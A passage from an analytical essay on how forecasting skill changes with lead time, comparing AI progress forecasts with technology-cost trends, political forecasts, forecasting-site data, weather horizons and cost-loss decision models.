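| 1 year | AI Digest survey, benchmarks | 0.67 to 0.75 | −0.6 to 0.23, trend | 1 or 2 |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey, AI companies' revenue | 0.59 to 0.66 | −2.0 to 0.24, trend | 1 |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey, public concern | −2.5 to −1.3 | – | 1 |
| 1 year | Cotra, time horizon | 0.8 so far | −0.2 to 0.3, trend | 1 |
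| 2 years | METR's long-run trend, time horizon | 0.71 | – | 1 |
| 2 years | AI researchers, open mathematics problem | 0.09 | – | 1 |
| 2 years | 2022 tournament's AI experts, MATH | At least 0.66 | About 0, trend | 1 |
| 3 years | 2022 tournament, Olympiad gold | 0.05 to 0.16 | – | 1 |
| 5 years | AI researchers in 2016, four milestones | 0.6 | 0.2, constant 50% | 3 or 4 |
| 5 years | Expert panel, FrontierMath in 2030 | 0.69 to 0.75 | Below 0, most trends | 1 |
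| 10 years | AI researchers in 2016, Putnam contest | 0.35 | – | 1 |
| 10 years or more | Arrival of human-level AI | – | – | 0 |

Forecasts of benchmark scores have beaten persistence by similar margins at one year, two years and five. None of the forecasts is securely ahead of a trend at any lead time. Cotra's forecast comes closest, but it beats only the trend since 2019 and does slightly worse than the trend since 2023.

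Some rows are fair to compare. AI Digest's respondents and the tournament's experts both gave point forecasts of benchmark records, and both sets of forecasts are scored by the same kind of error. Their results suggest that skill relative to persistence is only slightly lower at two years than at one. The two rows for METR's trend are also comparable because they use the same series and method.

A single curve through the whole table would be misleading. It would show more skill at one year than at six months, because the shortest lead times include a mathematical breakthrough that few people expected, while the one-year forecasts include benchmark scores that nearly everyone expected to rise. The longer lead times also overrepresent questions that fast progress has already settled. For example, the Putnam contest is only one of many milestones in the 2016 survey, and the FrontierMath forecast's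 score is nearly certain four years early only because the record is already close to 100%.

The outcomes in the last column also can't be counted as about 25 independent results. Most of them reflect the same burst of progress since late 2024, so a slow 2025 would have changed more than half of them.

### What technology costs show about trends

Studies outside AI cover far more outcomes. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested how well past trends predicted later costs for the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly.

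In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with variance σ². A forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and extends it from the latest cost. Her forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The shocks of τ years add up, which gives a variance of σ²τ. Her estimate of the yearly change also has a variance of σ²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². The variance of her error is therefore

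σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when τ is greater than m. If someone projects further ahead than her data go back, the main risk is therefore that she has the wrong slope.

Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts to check the formula. For every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the five previous yearly changes and forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts, many of which overlap. The errors grew with lead time about as the formula predicts, but the mean squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size, apparently because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. A version of the model in which part of each shock carries over into the next year matched the errors well. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than the trends implied.

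Solar panels make a good worked case. Their cost fell by about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, and σ was 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29. The standard deviation is 0.54 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 1.7 either way. Letting shocks carry over increases this to a factor of 2.1. The table gives the same figures for other lead times (own calculation from the paper's estimates, using mean squared errors of logarithms for the skill):

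| Years ahead | Typical error, basic formula | Typical error, shocks carry over | Trend's skill against persistence, shocks carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.1 | 0.62 |
| 20 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 3.2 | 0.72 |

As lead time grows, a forecast that extrapolates a strong, steady trend becomes less precise, but its skill against persistence keeps rising, as it did for METR's trend. Such a forecast may therefore have no skill horizon when measured against persistence.

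The same formula gives a rough idea of how far ahead anyone can project METR's time horizons. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, the record grew by 3.8, 2.2 and 2.9 doublings in successive years, an average of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, this trend gives 38 hours for the end of 2026, close to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. The expected error one year ahead was a factor of about two, so the close match was partly luck. For the end of 2028, the trend gives about 2,300 hours with a typical error of a factor of four, a range from under four months of full-time human work to more than four years (own calculation).

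Even this range is too narrow, because three yearly changes are too few to estimate σ. Farmer and Lafond correct for a small sample by multiplying the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. This factor is undefined when m is 3, because the denominator is zero.

### Forecasts of politics up to 25 years ahead

Forecasts based on judgement can also have skill at long range, at least on slow-moving subjects. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

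The baseline in the next table is the base rate for each period, known only in hindsight, which makes it a demanding test (own calculation from the published Brier scores, which are rounded to two decimals):

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | About 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | Below 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Borders and secession, both groups | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

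Specialists in nuclear proliferation still showed considerable skill when forecasting 25 years ahead. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters, and both groups had lost most of their skill on borders by then. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a commentary on the study, compares how often forecasts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. The figure was 97% for the proliferation specialists' 25-year forecasts and 86% for forecasts of border changes only five years ahead, so subject mattered more than lead time.

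These results come from few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and three of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia. Forecasters also could only give probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, so one who saw a 3% risk had to answer 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing quantities with known warning signs to give forecasters a fair chance. In 1997, for example, an expert could already see which countries had weapons programmes. Few AI questions concern quantities like these, although some come close. A data centre takes years to build, so a forecaster can see part of next year's computing capacity under construction today. Forecasters may get no such warning of a new training method.

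### Accuracy by lead time on forecasting sites

Public forecasting sites have thousands of settled questions, but their scores don't show a clear relationship between skill and lead time. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, analysed community forecasts for 798 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where anyone can record predictions. On PredictionBook, the Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so distant events seem easier to predict. On Metaculus, the score worsened from 0.151 to 0.169 as lead times grew longer.

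The PredictionBook result probably comes from the mix of questions, a problem that Grilo's Metaculus figures share. A forecaster who always gave the correct base rate would also score 0.140 if 17% of the events happened, and would score better if fewer did (own calculation). The improvement with lead time is therefore not evidence of greater skill.

niplav, a blogger who studied the same two sites, separated the effects. For any one question, early forecasts were generally less accurate than late ones. Between questions, those with longer ranges generally received more accurate forecasts. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a correlation between range and accuracy of 0.02 on one site and −0.02 on the other. niplav concluded that the data do not easily show how far ahead forecasts become no better than random.

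Rethink Priorities did find that events happened less often than people forecast, and that this gap grew with lead time. A correction fitted to half of the PredictionBook forecasts would change a stated 80% to 74% for events less than a year away and to 58% for events more than five years away (own calculation from the fitted lines). Rethink Priorities advises treating the fitted lines with caution, and applying them to AI would be riskier still. They would have improved the early Metaculus forecasts, which expected too many AI developments, but worsened forecasts of AI's mathematical achievements by lowering probabilities that were already far too low.

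Even large forecasting sites have little long-range data. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, forecasts made five years before a question was settled could be scored for only eight Metaculus questions on any topic. In Grilo's figures from March 2023, forecasts made three years ahead could be scored for only one AI question.

### Why there is no single horizon

Weather forecasts have no single skill horizon either. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) puts the horizon at under ten days for very detailed forecasts and up to a year for monthly average sea temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific. In the northern hemisphere, it is also longer in winter than in summer. Averaging extends the horizon because it removes unpredictable detail and leaves slower changes that forecasters can predict.

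Asking a coarser question about AI can have a similar effect. Suppose the odds of success on a benchmark triple every year. A forecaster expects the record to reach 50% in exactly three years, and her uncertainty about the timing has a standard deviation of one year. Someone could ask her for the score on that date, or ask whether the record will first reach 50% within 18 months of it either way. The table shows her expected skill if her beliefs are well calibrated (own calculation):

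| Question | Her probability | Naive probability | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the score on the date be between 45% and 55%? | 14% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Will the score first reach 50% within the three-year window? | 87% | 15% | 0.82 |

The naive forecaster considers every score equally likely when forecasting a score, and every date in the next 20 years equally likely when forecasting a date. The forecaster has the same knowledge in both cases. A one-year error in timing moves the score to 25% or 75%, which makes a precise score forecast badly wrong but leaves the date well inside the 20-year window.

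The three-year window looks so predictable partly because its baseline is weak. If the naive forecaster also extended the trend and was equally unsure of the timing, she would give the same probabilities, and the skill would be zero on both questions. A statement such as "AI forecasts have skill three years ahead" means little without the target, its precision and the baseline.

A forecast's skill depends at least as much on its target as on its lead time. AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmarks and public concern at the same time for the same date. They easily beat persistence on benchmarks but lost to it on public concern. Averaging several benchmarks can reduce the error due to chance in a single release, but not the error due to a change in the overall pace of progress.

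### Forecasts of AGI

People most want to check forecasts of artificial general intelligence, and none of these has come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of settled forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. It also notes that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some forecasts may never be settled because their wording is too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives imprecise wording as one reason old long-range forecasts are hard to score.

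A scorer can already check the early dates in an AGI forecast, but they provide little evidence. Suppose that in 2025 one forecaster had a median of 2030 and another had a median of 2060, and each assumed a constant yearly chance of arrival. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, that favours the later median by only 1.8 to one, which is too little to settle the dispute. If it has arrived, that favours the earlier median by 5.3 to one (own calculation).

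Another option is to trust people who have done well on shorter-term questions. The nuclear forecasts give this some support, since proliferation specialists had an advantage at 10 years and kept it at 25. In the forecasts about borders, expertise gave no advantage even at short range, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts. A good record may therefore carry over to longer lead times within the same subject.

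A forecasting record is harder to apply to a different kind of event. Tetlock and colleagues also asked about nuclear war. The proliferation specialists considered it less likely than the others did over the first 10 and 25 years. No such war occurred, so the specialists' average Brier score was 0.01 and the others' was 0.06. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Forecasters who dismiss a rare event score best until it happens. The record also would not help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for the more distant future, because both put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at about 40%.

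General forecasting ability may carry over poorly to AI. Alexander calls this a "forecasting anomaly", where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than AI experts did to results that AI later achieved. The most relevant evidence about someone's AGI forecast is probably their record on AI questions from several different years, which almost nobody has yet.

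### When the pace of progress changes

Any skill measured on past data could disappear if AI progress starts to work differently. The best evidence of such a change is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

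The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The estimate was 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI, which found an acceleration after the first reasoning models in 2024, cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

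Few forecasters expected a change this large. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A change of pace does not reduce every kind of skill to zero. For a steadily rising measure, skill against persistence depends only on the forecast pace and the actual one (own calculation):

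| Actual pace compared with the past | Forecast: old pace | Forecast: 1.5 times | Forecast: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A forecaster loses all her skill if she expects the pace to double and it doesn't, but only half if she misses a real doubling. The middle forecast scores at least 0.5 in every row, so it is a sensible choice while the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. A change of pace is also a forecaster's best chance to beat a trend baseline, because the trend is then wrong and she may have seen why.

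Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs also include several clear breaks in pace, which their measured errors take into account, and trends were still useful on average. Longer histories gave better forecasts in their tests, as expected if each technology's rate of progress were fairly stable. But for METR's time horizons, the shorter history gave the better one-year forecast at the end of 2024.

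None of this evidence covers a technology that takes over much of its own development. Farmer and Lafond cite studies suggesting that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so steady trends may last only a few decades even for ordinary technologies. If AI's effect on AI research keeps growing, future forecast errors will be larger than past ones suggest. Forecasters may also find it harder to learn from their errors, since Kinniment and colleagues report that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

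### Skill and usefulness

A forecast can beat its baseline without helping anyone to make a better decision, as often happens near the weather horizon. Meteorologists study this with the cost-loss model. A user can pay a cost C to protect herself against an event, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if it happens. Protection always costs C, while doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. She should therefore protect herself when

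p > C/L

A forecast has value only if it changes what she does. Its value is the share of the avoidable expense that it saves her:

value = (E_naive − E_forecast)/(E_naive − E_perfect)

E_naive is her average expense if she uses only the base rate, E_forecast if she follows the forecasts, and E_perfect if she always knows what will happen.

Finley's tornado forecasts had value for some users even though their Brier skill against climatology was about −0.9. A user who protected herself whenever he forecast a tornado would have saved money if her cost/loss ratio (C/L) was between 0.9% and 28%. At a C/L of 1.8%, the base rate, his forecasts would have saved 52% of the avoidable expense. At a C/L of 50%, following them would have cost her more than ignoring them (own calculation from the table of his forecasts).

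Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had very little skill against persistence, but they could have led to opposite decisions. Suppose that in October 2022 an organization could spend $50,000 to prepare for AI reaching that standard by July 2025, and would lose $1 million if it was unprepared. It should prepare if the probability is above 5%. The experts' 8.6% would have led it to prepare, while the superforecasters' 2.3% would have led it not to, and it would have lost $1 million. If preparing had cost $200,000, neither forecast would have led it to prepare, so the difference between them would have had no value. One outcome isn't enough to show which group's forecasts are more valuable in general.

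Forecasts with high skill can also have no value. AI Digest's respondents had a skill of about 0.7 against persistence on benchmarks, but a company that already planned for the trend to continue would have learned little from their forecasts. The trend is the right baseline for such a company.

The time needed to act sets a minimum useful lead time. If a government takes two years to build a safeguard, an accurate forecast six months ahead comes too late. A company that can change its plans in a month has little need for a five-year forecast. Users should therefore look for skill at the lead time their own decision requires, which may be much shorter than the longest lead time at which forecasts have skill.

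The model assumes that protection reduces the damage without changing the probability of the event. That is reasonable for a tornado, but a government that restricts or funds AI research may change when a capability arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that decision-makers can't infer from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular action would raise or lower that chance. It recommends conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each possible policy. These would be more useful to a government choosing between policies, but only the forecast for the policy it adopts could be scored.
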